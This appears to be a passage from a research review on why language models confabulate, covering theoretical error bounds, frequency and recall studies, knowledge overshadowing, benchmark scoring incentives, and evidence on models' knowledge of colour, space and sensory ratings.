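On the frequency account, a model learns facts through repetition, so it should learn a fact that its training text states thousands of times and have to guess at one stated once or never. According to *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026), two papers from 2023 did much to establish this idea. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on a question correlated strongly with the number of training documents that mention the person or thing it asks about. Mallen and colleagues found that models reliably recalled facts only about popular people and things. Neither finding requires a theory of meaning. Kalai and colleagues have since derived part of the account mathematically.

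### From checking statements to writing them

Kalai and colleagues start with the task of deciding whether a statement is valid, which seems easier than writing one. They show that any base model can be used to do this, and that a model that does it badly must also write many errors.

Suppose the plausible statements on some subject divide into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors, with |*V*| and |*E*| members. The training text comes from a distribution *p* that contains no errors, which is a generous assumption. The base model gives each statement *x* a probability *p̂*(*x*), and err is the total probability that it gives to members of *E*. To use the model as a checker, accept a statement if its probability is above 1/|*E*| and reject it otherwise. Then test the checker on a mixture in which half the statements come from *p* and half are random members of *E*. The share it gets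 wrong is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "Is it valid?". The bound is:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The last term, δ, is the gap between how often the model writes statements that the checker accepts and how often such statements occur in the training distribution. If *A* is the set of these statements, then δ = |*p̂*(*A*) − *p*(*A*)|.

The bound follows in four steps:

1. Suppose the checker wrongly accepts a fraction *a* of all the errors. Each has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the model writes one of them with probability at least *a*.
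2. Suppose the checker wrongly rejects a fraction *b* of the statements from *p*. By the definition of δ, the model writes rejected statements with probability at least *b* − δ.
3. Some rejected statements are valid, but each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so together they account for at most |*V*|/|*E*|. The rest of *b* − δ falls on errors.
4. Adding the errors from steps 1 and 3 gives err ≥ *a* + *b* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ. The checker's error rate on the mixture is (*a* + *b*)/2, so *a* + *b* = 2·err_iiv.

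For example, if a person's birthday is missing from the training text, a model might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. *V* contains the true date and *E* contains the 364 false ones. Each date gets a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the checker rejects them all. It is right about the false dates but wrong about the true one, so err_iiv is 1/2. Since it accepts nothing, δ is 0. The bound gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364 ≈ 99.7%, and the actual rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

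### Counting facts that appear once

Predicting an error rate from the text alone requires an estimate of how many facts are missing from it. Kalai and colleagues adapt a method from Alan Turing, which uses the number of things seen exactly once to estimate how much remains unseen. If a visitor to an island sees 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%.

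The singleton rate applies Turing's estimate to facts. It is sr = |*S*|/*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples and *S* is the set of questions that they answer exactly once. Suppose a collection contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only statement of that person's birthday, so the singleton rate is 20%. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would concern people whose birthdays are not in the collection. A model that has to name a date for these people will nearly always be wrong, so it will make errors on about 20% of birthdays.

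The exact theorem subtracts some small terms. With probability at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|*E*_c| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where min|*E*_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, here 364. With 100 million statements, the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 18% if δ is negligible. With 1 million statements, the allowance for sampling luck grows to 0.118 and the bound falls to about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate close to sr, so for large collections the bound is nearly as high as it could be.

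The theorem uses the facts that appear only once in the training text to estimate how many others the text leaves out. The unavoidable errors concern the missing facts, and a model could still memorise every fact that appears once. The theorem therefore does not show that models are less likely to get a fact wrong if it is stated 50 times rather than twice, which requires a further assumption about imperfect memory. It also assumes that the facts follow no pattern and that users ask about them in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Users who ask about obscure people more often than writers mention them would see more errors.

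The proof by Kalai and colleagues contains no reference to grounding and does not depend on next-word prediction. They allow the training distribution to include "multimodal inputs", such as images. A learner with a camera would face the same bound, because seeing a person does not reveal their birthday.

The general inequality is compatible with form-meaning arguments, because anything that makes valid statements hard to recognise raises err_iiv. If text conveyed nothing about the colours of things, a text-only model would be bad at judging whether statements about colour are valid, and the inequality would imply errors about colour. Only the singleton theorem ties errors to rarity, and it covers only facts without a pattern. Many perceptual facts have patterns, so someone who has never seen a particular species of frog can reasonably guess how its skin feels.

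### Why the bound applies to base models

The bound is only informative if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. If a model writes the statements in *A* less often than they occur in the training distribution, raising all their probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions. Pretraining adjusts the model to make such improvements, so it should remove most of the gap. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, which means giving probabilities that match how often things happen. A weather forecaster is calibrated in a similarly weak sense if her average forecast is a 30% chance of rain and it rains on 30% of days.

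A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors, and this doesn't contradict the theorem. That reply is far more common in the model's output than in the training text, so δ is close to 1 and the bound falls below zero. Kalai and colleagues also describe a program that answers from a fixed database and a calculator and otherwise abstains. They conclude that confabulation is inevitable only for base models, whereas Floridi and colleagues think it is inevitable for language models in general.

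Later training has other aims besides predicting text, so it can move a model away from calibration. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. Abstaining more often than the training text would suggest helps prevent confabulation. Poor calibration doesn't prevent it by itself, since an overconfident model is also badly calibrated.

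### Tests that reward guessing

Finished chatbots could say "I don't know" instead of guessing, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A random guess at a birthday therefore has an expected score of 1/365, while abstaining scores 0. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

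Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If *t* is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% sure should then abstain, which scores 0, because answering has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1. The incentive argument is sound, but they ran no experiment to show that changing the tests would reduce confabulation.

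Some tests already penalise false answers. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall from Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, deducts points for wrong answers but not for refusals. Its index runs from −100 to 100, and a model with equal numbers of right and wrong answers scores 0. The best models scored only slightly above 0 when the test launched in November 2025. On a later leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46. Claude Fable 5.1 answers 68% of the questions correctly, which implies that it answers about 22% wrongly and declines about 10%. So when it doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one about two times out of three and declines the rest of the time.

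Artificial Analysis reports that MiniCPM5-1B has the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, on another version of the leaderboard. This model has about 1 billion parameters, so it is unlikely to have stored more facts than the largest models. It presumably declines most of the questions it can't answer. Rarity and model size may predict which facts a model lacks, but whether it confabulates about them also depends on how its developers trained it to respond. Artificial Analysis (2026) has since added rewards for calibrated confidence to a separate index, and now varies the wording of the "I don't know" option in one of its tests.

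### Ten references on each topic

Smith and colleagues tried to predict recall from model size and frequency together. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from climate change, which has about 1.2 million works in the OpenAlex catalogue, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, which has 32. The models produced 8,913 references. A program, SourceVerify, looked up each one and compared its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with real records, and a language model judged whether it was relevant. The quality score, between 0 and 1, was the product of the authenticity and relevance scores.

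The automatic marking seems reliable. Human raters agreed with SourceVerify on 94.4% of ratings, and in that sample it never accepted an invented reference as real. Smith co-founded SourceVerify and so has a financial interest in it, but the other four authors ran this comparison and excluded his ratings.

The main analysis covers 16 models from four families, all of them "dense" models, which use every parameter for each token. The fitted formula is:

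quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

*P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of works on the topic, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The formula gives these predictions for the most and least common topics:

| Model size | Climate change (1.2 million works) | Rural school dropout prevention (32 works) |
| --- | --- | --- |
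| 8 billion parameters | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion parameters | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion parameters | 0.81 | 0.35 |

A tenfold increase in parameters improves the prediction as much as a 1,650-fold increase in the number of works. Smith and colleagues explain the pattern by superposition, which means that a network stores more facts than it has dimensions, so the facts overlap and interfere. In their account, repetition strengthens a fact's signal, and a larger network has less interference. They acknowledge that the data fit this explanation but don't rule out others.

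The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in quality across these models and topics. Size alone accounts for 42.1%, and frequency adds 17.8%. The reported figure rises to between 74% and 94% within single families, but these results rest on only three to six model sizes per family and seem to reflect mainly how quality grows with size, so they add little to the case for frequency. Two models with the same number of parameters could differ in quality by as much as 0.23, which neither size nor topic frequency can explain.

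Quality was positively correlated with topic frequency in 37 of the 38 models, with a median rank correlation of 0.55. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, is a partial exception. It scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout prevention, but its correlation across all 24 topics was 0.02. Smith and colleagues suggest that it recalls most references too well for frequency to make much difference. They also estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rarer topic, though the published formula gives about 33 trillion. Both figures are long extrapolations from models with at most 405 billion parameters.

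Citation counts provide a second test. If repetition matters, small models should recall mainly famous papers, and larger models should also recall less famous ones. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405B version. The smallest models also seem to build their wrong answers from common material. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different publication years, and Qwen3 8B used the surname "Smith" in all 24 topics.

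The study's design limits what it shows about confabulation. The prompt asked for a list of ten references with no commentary, so a model that would normally say it could name only three papers had little chance to do so. The quality score also drops when a model lists a real but irrelevant paper, which isn't a confabulation.

The measure of frequency is indirect too. Smith and colleagues had no access to the training text, so they counted works in a catalogue. That count reflects both how often a topic comes up and how many correct answers exist. A model can name any ten of 1.2 million works on climate change, but only 32 works exist in the catalogue for the rarest topic. Some of the apparent effect of frequency may therefore come from the number of acceptable answers.

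The study's main limitation for the dispute about meaning is that it tested only citations. People learn citations from words, so the perceptual prediction does not imply that models will have special difficulty with them. The study supports the frequency account, but it does not test the perceptual prediction because it includes no questions about colours, textures or sounds.

### Stored facts that models fail to recall

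The largest models seem to have learned most of the rare facts they get wrong, at least those in Wikipedia. This contradicts the simplest version of the frequency account, which holds that models confabulate about rare facts because they never learned them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the original passage up to the answer and had it complete the statement or answer a question about it. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, two of which reversed the fact, and required the model to be right most of the time on all four.

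GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. Calderon and colleagues then compared facts from the most viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least viewed fifth. The results for Gemini 3 Pro, answering without any step-by-step reasoning, were:

| | Most viewed pages | Least viewed pages | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 points |
| Stored facts recalled | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 points |

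Rarity still predicts errors here, but mostly because the model fails to retrieve what it has stored. When Gemini 3 Pro could reason before answering, its recall improved by 20.1 points for the rarer facts and 11.3 points for the popular ones. Smaller models stored fewer of the facts. Gemma 3 failed to store 85% of them with 1 billion parameters and 23% with 27 billion.

This counts against explaining these errors with Kalai and colleagues' singleton theorem, which concerns facts missing from the training text. It fits Smith and colleagues' weak-signal account somewhat better. However, the original passage may help a model infer an answer it hasn't stored, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable answers. Page views are also only a proxy for frequency in the training text, though *What Improves During Pretraining?* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that even searches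 of that text can undercount facts.

### Famous people, obscure facts

A person's popularity can be a poor guide to how often texts state a particular fact about them. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) contains 9,045 questions that annotators wrote from Wikipedia tables on popular subjects. Each answer is a list of three to ten items. One question asks which Bruno Mars songs were nominated for a choreography award in years when he was both performer and choreographer. Few of the many texts that mention Bruno Mars list those songs. Of 34 models, the best without step-by-step reasoning scored below 37% on a measure that penalises both missing and false items.

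A low score on such a test may reflect omissions more than confabulations. *ListQA* combines the two, but *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) partly separates them. It uses 1,094 questions about rare facts, each with several documented answers. Open-weight models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gave all the documented answers to 5.48% of the questions on average, and the best model with more than a trillion parameters did so for 52.38%. The models mainly failed by giving only some of the documented answers, which makes a reply incomplete but not necessarily false.

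Region is an even rougher proxy for rarity. In the review *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) describe earlier tests in which models ranked American holidays accurately but did much worse on holidays in regions with less presence online. Some newer results don't follow this pattern. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), the models Velvet-14B and Apertus-8B correctly answered 66% and 68% of questions about Africa, and both correctly answered 59% of those about Europe. This may be because trivia writers choose better-known facts about distant places, in which case the questions about Africa may not concern rare facts.

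*Remembering Unequally* (2025) compares how well models recall the coauthors of highly cited and less cited researchers. Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek R1 both did better on highly cited researchers, but they shared no regional pattern. The gap was largest in East and South-East Asia for Llama 4 Scout and in North America for DeepSeek R1.

The frequency account predicts more errors about recent events and about many older ones, because text collected before an event contains nothing about it and modern websites contain little about many older events. Badhe and colleagues cite evidence of both problems, including models that give outdated information about recent changes. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran weighted their questions toward 2017–2024 because they expected models to have seen less about those years. However, questions about different periods differ in subject and difficulty, so a lower score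 for one period would not by itself show that rarity was the cause.

### Errors on facts that models can recall

Some errors remain even when a model can recall the relevant facts. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 questions. Each describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar candidates, then adds a fact that rules one out. Their hypothetical example describes a physicist who could be Albert Einstein or Enrico Fermi, then adds that he did not formulate special relativity. They tested separately whether each model could recall the deciding facts.

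Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. Gemini also helped write the questions, which may have favoured it. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning chose wrongly 10.3% of the time, and in 53% of those cases it had answered both separate questions correctly. A simple count of how often texts state each fact would not predict these failures.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether models tend to choose famous names. They measured fame by the views, length and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia page. Such a tendency would produce more errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, but every model setting produced fewer. For GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning, the error rate was 8.2% when the wrong candidate was more famous and 13.5% otherwise.

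This result counts against the idea that models simply favor famous people, but frequency in the training text could still explain it. Training text contains more information about famous people, so a model has had more opportunity to learn the fact that rules a famous candidate out. Hu and colleagues think the errors come from strong associations between particular people and attributes, such as Einstein and relativity. They did not measure how often these pairs occur in training text, so this explanation remains untested.

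Their second set of questions is closer to the subject of grounding arguments. One example is whether someone should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, although a car wash is no use without the car. Ackermann and Emanuilov would probably attribute this to the lack of a practical sense of objects. Hu and colleagues attribute it to frequency, because texts often connect short distances with walking. On 500 questions of this general kind, the four models' error rates ranged from 3.6% to 36.4%. Without counts from the training text, these results don't distinguish between the two explanations. The mistakes are also bad advice rather than false statements about the world, so they are at most indirect evidence about confabulation.

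### When one fact displaces another

A common fact can also displace a rarer one that resembles it. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that names Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. "North Korea" is so strongly associated with its leader that the word "singer" has too little effect on the answer.

Zhang and colleagues studied this under controlled conditions by training models from scratch on sequences of randomly chosen tokens. Each experiment used two groups of sequences that shared most of their tokens but had different endings. The common ending had *m* examples and the rare one had *n*, with ratios *m*/*n* from 2:1 to 100:1. They calculated a relative error rate by dividing how often a model gave the common ending when the rare one was correct by how often it gave the common ending when that was correct.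 This rate rose in proportion to the logarithm of *m*/*n*, so each doubling of the ratio added about the same amount. The pattern must end eventually, because an error rate can't grow without limit.

The random token sequences referred to nothing, so even a perfect understanding of English would not have helped a reader learn them. One pattern displaced another because it was more common, and a lack of grounding played no part. An error like the one about the singer can therefore arise without any failure to connect words with things, though this doesn't prove that grounding is irrelevant to mistakes in ordinary language.

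Displacement also means that researchers need to count how often texts state a fact's close neighbours, as well as the fact itself. Suppose texts state each of two facts 100 times, but one has a close neighbour that texts state 10,000 times. Counting only the facts themselves would predict the same error rate for both, while Zhang and colleagues' results imply more errors for the fact with the common neighbour. Weatherby's guess that a model filled the book on Adorno and mathematics with claims from better-known debates describes the same process. Zhang and colleagues also found that more frequent knowledge tended to displace less frequent knowledge in Olmo, a model with public training text.

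Larger models made more of these errors in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, which seems to conflict with Smith and colleagues' study of references, where larger models did better. The two findings could both be true if larger models store more rare facts but also generalise more readily between nearly identical sentences, though neither study tests this.

Most of the evidence from real models is correlational, but Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, changed the training text. They trained small models to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early in training, the models tended to choose whichever country they had seen mentioned more often. This tendency favours France, which had 211.5 million mentions to Brazil's 67.3 million, although Brazil is about 15 times larger. When the researchers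 selected text that mentioned countries about equally often, the tendency became much weaker and the models learned the correct comparison sooner. Selecting the text also changed its subject matter, so mention counts may not be the only cause.

The same early preference appeared in OLMo-2 32B, a much larger model trained on ordinary text. At its first public checkpoint, frequency was the best predictor of its choices in 15 of 18 versions of the task. It later learned to make many of the comparisons correctly. In the small models, the preference weakened but never disappeared, and accuracy stayed higher when the correct answer was also the more common name.

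A fair test of the perceptual prediction would have to allow for displacement. The proposed beetle experiment would need to count statements about similar beetles, as well as match facts by how often texts state them. If a model wrongly says that a rare beetle is red, the reason may be that texts so often describe ladybirds as red. Without the count, researchers could mistake this error for one caused by never having seen the beetle.

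## Are models worse at facts people learn by seeing and touching?

Nobody seems to have run the beetle experiment, but researchers have tested what models know about the colour, size and position of ordinary things, and have compared models' ratings of words with people's. The results are relevant to the perceptual prediction, about facts people learn through their senses, and to the text-bias prediction, about texts that misreport the world. None of these studies compares perceptual facts with other facts that appear equally often in text, so the rarity of perceptual facts in text could explain much of any gap they find.

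### What people leave unsaid

The counts of green and yellow bananas are lopsided because people tend to leave the obvious unsaid, a habit researchers call reporting bias. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) give another example in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, where they note that "people murder" is a more likely word pair than "people breathe".

Counts can also mislead because of what people choose to name. Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, searched Wikipedia for the colours of common things and found that the top colour for penguins was blue. The "blue penguin" is a species with its own article, while few writers say that penguins are black and white. A human reader would not conclude that most penguins are blue. The text-bias prediction depends on whether what a model learns from such passages is closer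 to what a reader would conclude or to the raw counts.

### The colours of 521 objects

Paik and colleagues compared models' answers with online workers' ratings of 521 objects across 11 basic colours. For 198 of the objects, such as carrots and spinach, most of the ratings went to a single colour. The researchers then had 14 text-only models complete sentences such as "Most bananas are ...".

The models did no better than counting words. A program that always picks the colour word most often found before an object's name in Google Books was right for 43.9% of the one-colour objects. The best model, a version of RoBERTa, was right for 42.9%. Guessing would score about 9%. Across the whole set, the models' colour rankings also agreed more closely with the text than with the workers, so the text-bias prediction was correct at this scale.

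It did much less well a year later. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with far larger text-only models, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. They used a single prompt, "It is known that most bananas have the color", and compared the probabilities the models gave the 11 colour words. In some runs they put five solved examples before the prompt. The table gives their results for the largest versions on the one-colour objects. A correlation of 1 means a model ranked the colours in the same order as people or books did, and 0 means the rankings were unrelated.

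| Model | Typical colour correct | Correlation with people | Correlation with book counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 davinci, no examples | 71.2% | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3 davinci, five examples | 82.3% | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| PaLM 540B, no examples | 53.0% | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| PaLM 540B, five examples | 80.8% | 0.63 | 0.57 |

With five examples, both models were right nearly twice as often as the book counts. Their rankings were also closer to people's than to the books', though this was clear only in models above roughly 100 billion parameters. Without examples, the rankings were still closer to the books' than to people's.

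A handful of solved examples can't teach a model the colours of 198 objects, so it must have learned most of them in training. The examples probably just made it clear that the question was about typical colours. A base model is trained to continue text, and "green" is a plausible way to continue a sentence about a banana. Reporting bias may therefore affect what a model writes by default more than what it has learned. A different prompt with no examples also raised GPT-3's score over all 521 objects, from 55.5% to 62.2%.

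Liu and colleagues examined ten of PaLM's remaining errors on one-colour objects and found only one clear mistake, the claim that picnic baskets are red. The other nine came from ambiguous questions or from how the dataset was built. If that sample is representative, PaLM was clearly wrong about roughly 2% of the objects, though ten answers are too few to trust the figure.

Counts of adjacent words suggest that people seldom write that carrots are orange, but a model could still learn it from text. People may write it more often than the counts suggest, especially as the counts come from Google Books and Wikipedia and not from the models' own training text. Liu and colleagues also suggest that a large model may learn how "most" works, and so discount unusual colours that writers mention without it. Either explanation counts against the claim that text can't convey colour, but the model corrects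 for reporting bias only in the second.

Zhang and colleagues counted the colours people had given objects in a large set of labelled photographs. The most common label matched the workers' top colour for 80.2% of one-colour objects, compared with 35.5% for Wikipedia. GPT-3 had learned typical colours from text about as well as one could by counting labels on photographs, though the comparison is rough because the other studies used slightly different objects.

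GPT-3 and PaLM are now old models, and naming the colour of a carrot is no longer a serious test. Newer studies test finer judgements. In *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4, a 2023 model, rate how strongly each of 71 colours goes with each of 70 concepts, from "banana" to "justice". They specified the colours by hex codes, the six-character codes that web pages use for exact shades. These codes appear in the text of web pages near descriptions of what the pages show, so text contains information about colour beyond colour words.

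GPT-4's ratings had an average correlation of 0.71 with people's, or 0.73 when the researchers averaged ten answers. The correlation between two groups of people was 0.93. A version of the model that was given patches of colour reached 0.76, which was not reliably better. This suggests the model could do about as well from a colour's code as from a picture of it. Images may still be useful in training, since GPT-4 had probably already learned from them.

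How concentrated people's colour ratings were on a few colours predicted how well GPT-4 agreed with them. Once Mukherjee and colleagues allowed for that, it made no difference whether a concept was concrete or abstract. GPT-4 did well on "peach" and "lion" but badly on "bird" and "shoes", and it also did well on "love" and "above". People agreed less with one another on the concepts where GPT-4 did poorly. If the problem were that GPT-4 had never seen anything, one might instead expect it to do worst on things people know by sight.

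### Size, position and everyday physics

Colour may be unusually easy for models to learn. "Black" means much the same thing for shoes as for horses, so a model can learn it from one and apply it to the other. Other perceptual knowledge is harder to transfer between objects, and the evidence about it is weaker.

Zhang and colleagues extended the colour test to shape, material and relative size. Models trained on both images and text did better than text-only models but still showed reporting bias. Larger models did no better, but all the models tested were small compared with GPT-3, and results on colour had also seemed not to improve with size until someone tested a large enough model.

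Later results on size suggest that models learn some visual properties of objects better than others. *Benchmarking Attribute Discrimination in Infant-Scale Vision-Language Models* (2025) used computer-generated pictures of 67 kinds of everyday object, varying only their colour, size or texture. Models trained on images and text from the web connected colour words to the pictures well but were weaker at telling sizes apart. Models trained on the limited visual experience of infants distinguished sizes well but colours poorly, and had trouble connecting colour words to the pictures.

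Kamath and colleagues argue that captions cause the problem with spatial relations. Someone who posts a photo of a cat and a dog does not normally mention that the cat is to the left of the dog, how many animals there are, or that there are no parrots. The researchers searched LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned images from the web, for words that express such things, then checked samples by hand. They estimate that only 0.1% of the captions describe a spatial relation visible in the picture. By comparison, the word "black" appears in 3.2%.

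They then tested models on photographs of two household objects, with four captions to choose from. Versions of OpenCLIP trained on LAION scored between 26% and 31%, and guessing would score 25%. Across 32 versions, more data and computing power did not help, and neither did adding captions translated from other languages. So a model can learn from billions of pictures and still not connect "left of" to the positions of objects in a picture. Pictures supply the link to the world that Bender and Koller's octopus lacked, but people choose what to put in the captions, and they leave out the same things they leave out of other text.

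However, these failures don't match the division between perceptual and other knowledge. Among the commercial models in the same study, all from 2024 or earlier, OpenAI's o1 chose the right spatial caption 97.6% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 95.4%. Negation was much harder. Asked to pick the true caption of the form "a photo of a chair that is not red", o1 scored 64.7%, the best of any model, and GPT-4o scored 22.2%, slightly below chance. Nobody learns the word "not" by sight or touch, but captions omit negation just as they omit spatial relations.

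People include more of the missing information when asked for it. When Kamath and colleagues had people describe 100 photographs using the standard instructions from a popular dataset, 2 of the captions contained a negation. When the instructions asked for negations, 52 did. Further training on data with more counting also raised one model's counting score from 49.8% to 54.4%, while the same amount of ordinary data raised it only to 50.7%. The gain is small, but it fits the idea that part of the gap comes from what people write about pictures.

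All of these tests put a picture in front of the model, so a wrong answer contradicts the prompt, as an invented object in an image description does, rather than showing a false belief about the world at large. Written tests of everyday physics have a related problem. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 open-weight models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, on 4,374 items that asked whether a statement fitted a short description of a situation. The items covered 11 areas, from spatial relations such as left and right to social ones such as helping and hindering. Every model did worse than people, and scores varied widely between areas. But the situations were made up, so a model that misjudged them reasoned badly without necessarily stating anything false about the world.

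Few comparable tests cover models from 2025 and 2026. The closest are Hu and colleagues' questions about matters such as driving to a car wash.

### Rating how a flower smells

A larger body of work compares models with people on how strongly words relate to the senses. In surveys that psychologists call sensorimotor norms, people rate from 0 to 5 how much they experience "flower", for example, by smelling. The ratings cover six senses (the usual five and interoception, the sense of what is going on inside the body) and movements of five body parts. In other surveys, people rate how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine a word is.

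In *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 such questions about 4,442 words. On the dimensions that do not directly involve the senses or movement, the median correlation with people's ratings was 0.64 for GPT-3.5 and 0.77 for GPT-4. On the sensory and motor dimensions, it was 0.35 and 0.57. The gap narrowed from 0.29 for GPT-3.5 to 0.20 for GPT-4.

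The published version of the study, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), adds Google's PaLM and Gemini and uses a fairer standard. People disagree about these ratings too, so the researchers compared how well a model agreed with individual people to how well those people agreed with one another on each dimension. The table counts the dimensions on which they found no evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with one another.

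| Kind of dimension | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM | Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither sensory nor motor (7 dimensions) | 4 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Sensory (6 dimensions) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Motor (5 dimensions) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

All four models did worse when the body was involved, and three of them never reached the human standard in those cases. This is the clearest support for anything like the perceptual prediction.

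The evidence that images close the gap is weaker. GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned only from text. The correlation rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4 on the visual dimension, and from 0.26 to 0.91 on how easy a word is to imagine, but only from 0.38 to 0.58 on foot and leg movements. In the published study, GPT-4 improved more over GPT-3.5 on dimensions more closely related to vision. This relationship accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement between dimensions, but only 26% when Gemini was compared with PaLM.

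This would be expected if images had helped, but GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, most of them undisclosed, and Xu and colleagues say they could not isolate the effect of images. GPT-4 also improved on touch, which photographs do not record. Xu and colleagues suggest that visual knowledge carries over to touch, since people tend to see the things they handle, but general improvement would also explain the gain. Gemini, which also learned from images, did not match people on any sensory dimension, including vision.

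### How much of this is in the text?

A model's answers to a survey may understate what its training text contains. Two studies from 2026 look for the information directly in lists of numbers that represent words and are derived from text alone. They train a simple program to predict people's ratings from those numbers, then test it on words left out of its training.

Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, used a program to predict people's sensory and motor ratings of Mandarin words. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings averaged 0.62 across the 11 dimensions, ranging from 0.39 for taste to 0.78 for vision. For "breakfast", the program predicted 3.3 for vision and 3.0 for taste, while people gave 3.6 and 4.5.

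Predictions from text agreed with the researchers' ratings about as well as an earlier group of people did. When the researchers compared their ratings with an earlier Chinese survey that used the same 11 dimensions, the average correlation was also 0.62. The earlier survey covered only nouns, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that less knowledge may be missing than a correlation of 0.62 seems to imply.

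The low score for taste also conflicts with the results of a similar study. *Words that make SENSE* (Gupta, Mintz and Thomason, 2026) covered about 34,000 English words and phrases and found the reverse order, with predictions most accurate for taste and smell and least accurate for vision and hearing. The languages and methods differ, but the choice of measure probably explains much of the conflict. The English study used the average squared error. Most words, such as "justice" or "table", have almost nothing to do with taste, so a program that predicted a rating near zero for every word would have a small error. But that program would be useless for ranking words by taste, which is what the Chinese study measured. Neither result can settle whether taste is especially hard to learn from text.

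A model that has such information may not use it. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on abstract nouns such as "justice". The researchers asked each model to list four properties or situations that a word brought to mind, then sorted the answers into types, such as sensory, emotional and social. No model's pattern of answers correlated above 0.38 with people's, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. But when asked to rate 751 nouns instead, the best model reached 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.87.

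Larger models gave ratings closer to people's, but their lists of properties were no closer. In those lists, the models mentioned sensory and motor properties about as often as people did. They mentioned emotions and inner states too rarely and gave too many words that merely go with the noun. GPT-5.4 agreed with people about which nouns have sensory and motor properties slightly more than it did on average across all property types. In the rating task, however, two small Gemma models showed a specific weakness on the senses, as in Xu and colleagues' study. Whether models are especially weak on perception seems to depend a good deal on the question they are asked.

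### Why a different rating is not a false statement

In practice, the rating studies test how well models predict people's survey answers, not whether models confabulate about the senses. If people give "flower" an average of 4 for smell and a model gives it 2.5, the model has not said anything false about flowers. Its rating can't be wrong about how much it experiences flowers by smell either, because it doesn't smell them at all.

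A model could give poor sensory ratings and still get every relevant fact right. It might correctly answer that lemons are sour, that people squeeze them by hand and that vinegar smells sharp, yet rate "lemon" higher than "vinegar" for smell when most people would do the opposite. Conversely, a model that rated "carrot" as highly visual would agree with people on that rating, even if it also described carrots as blue.

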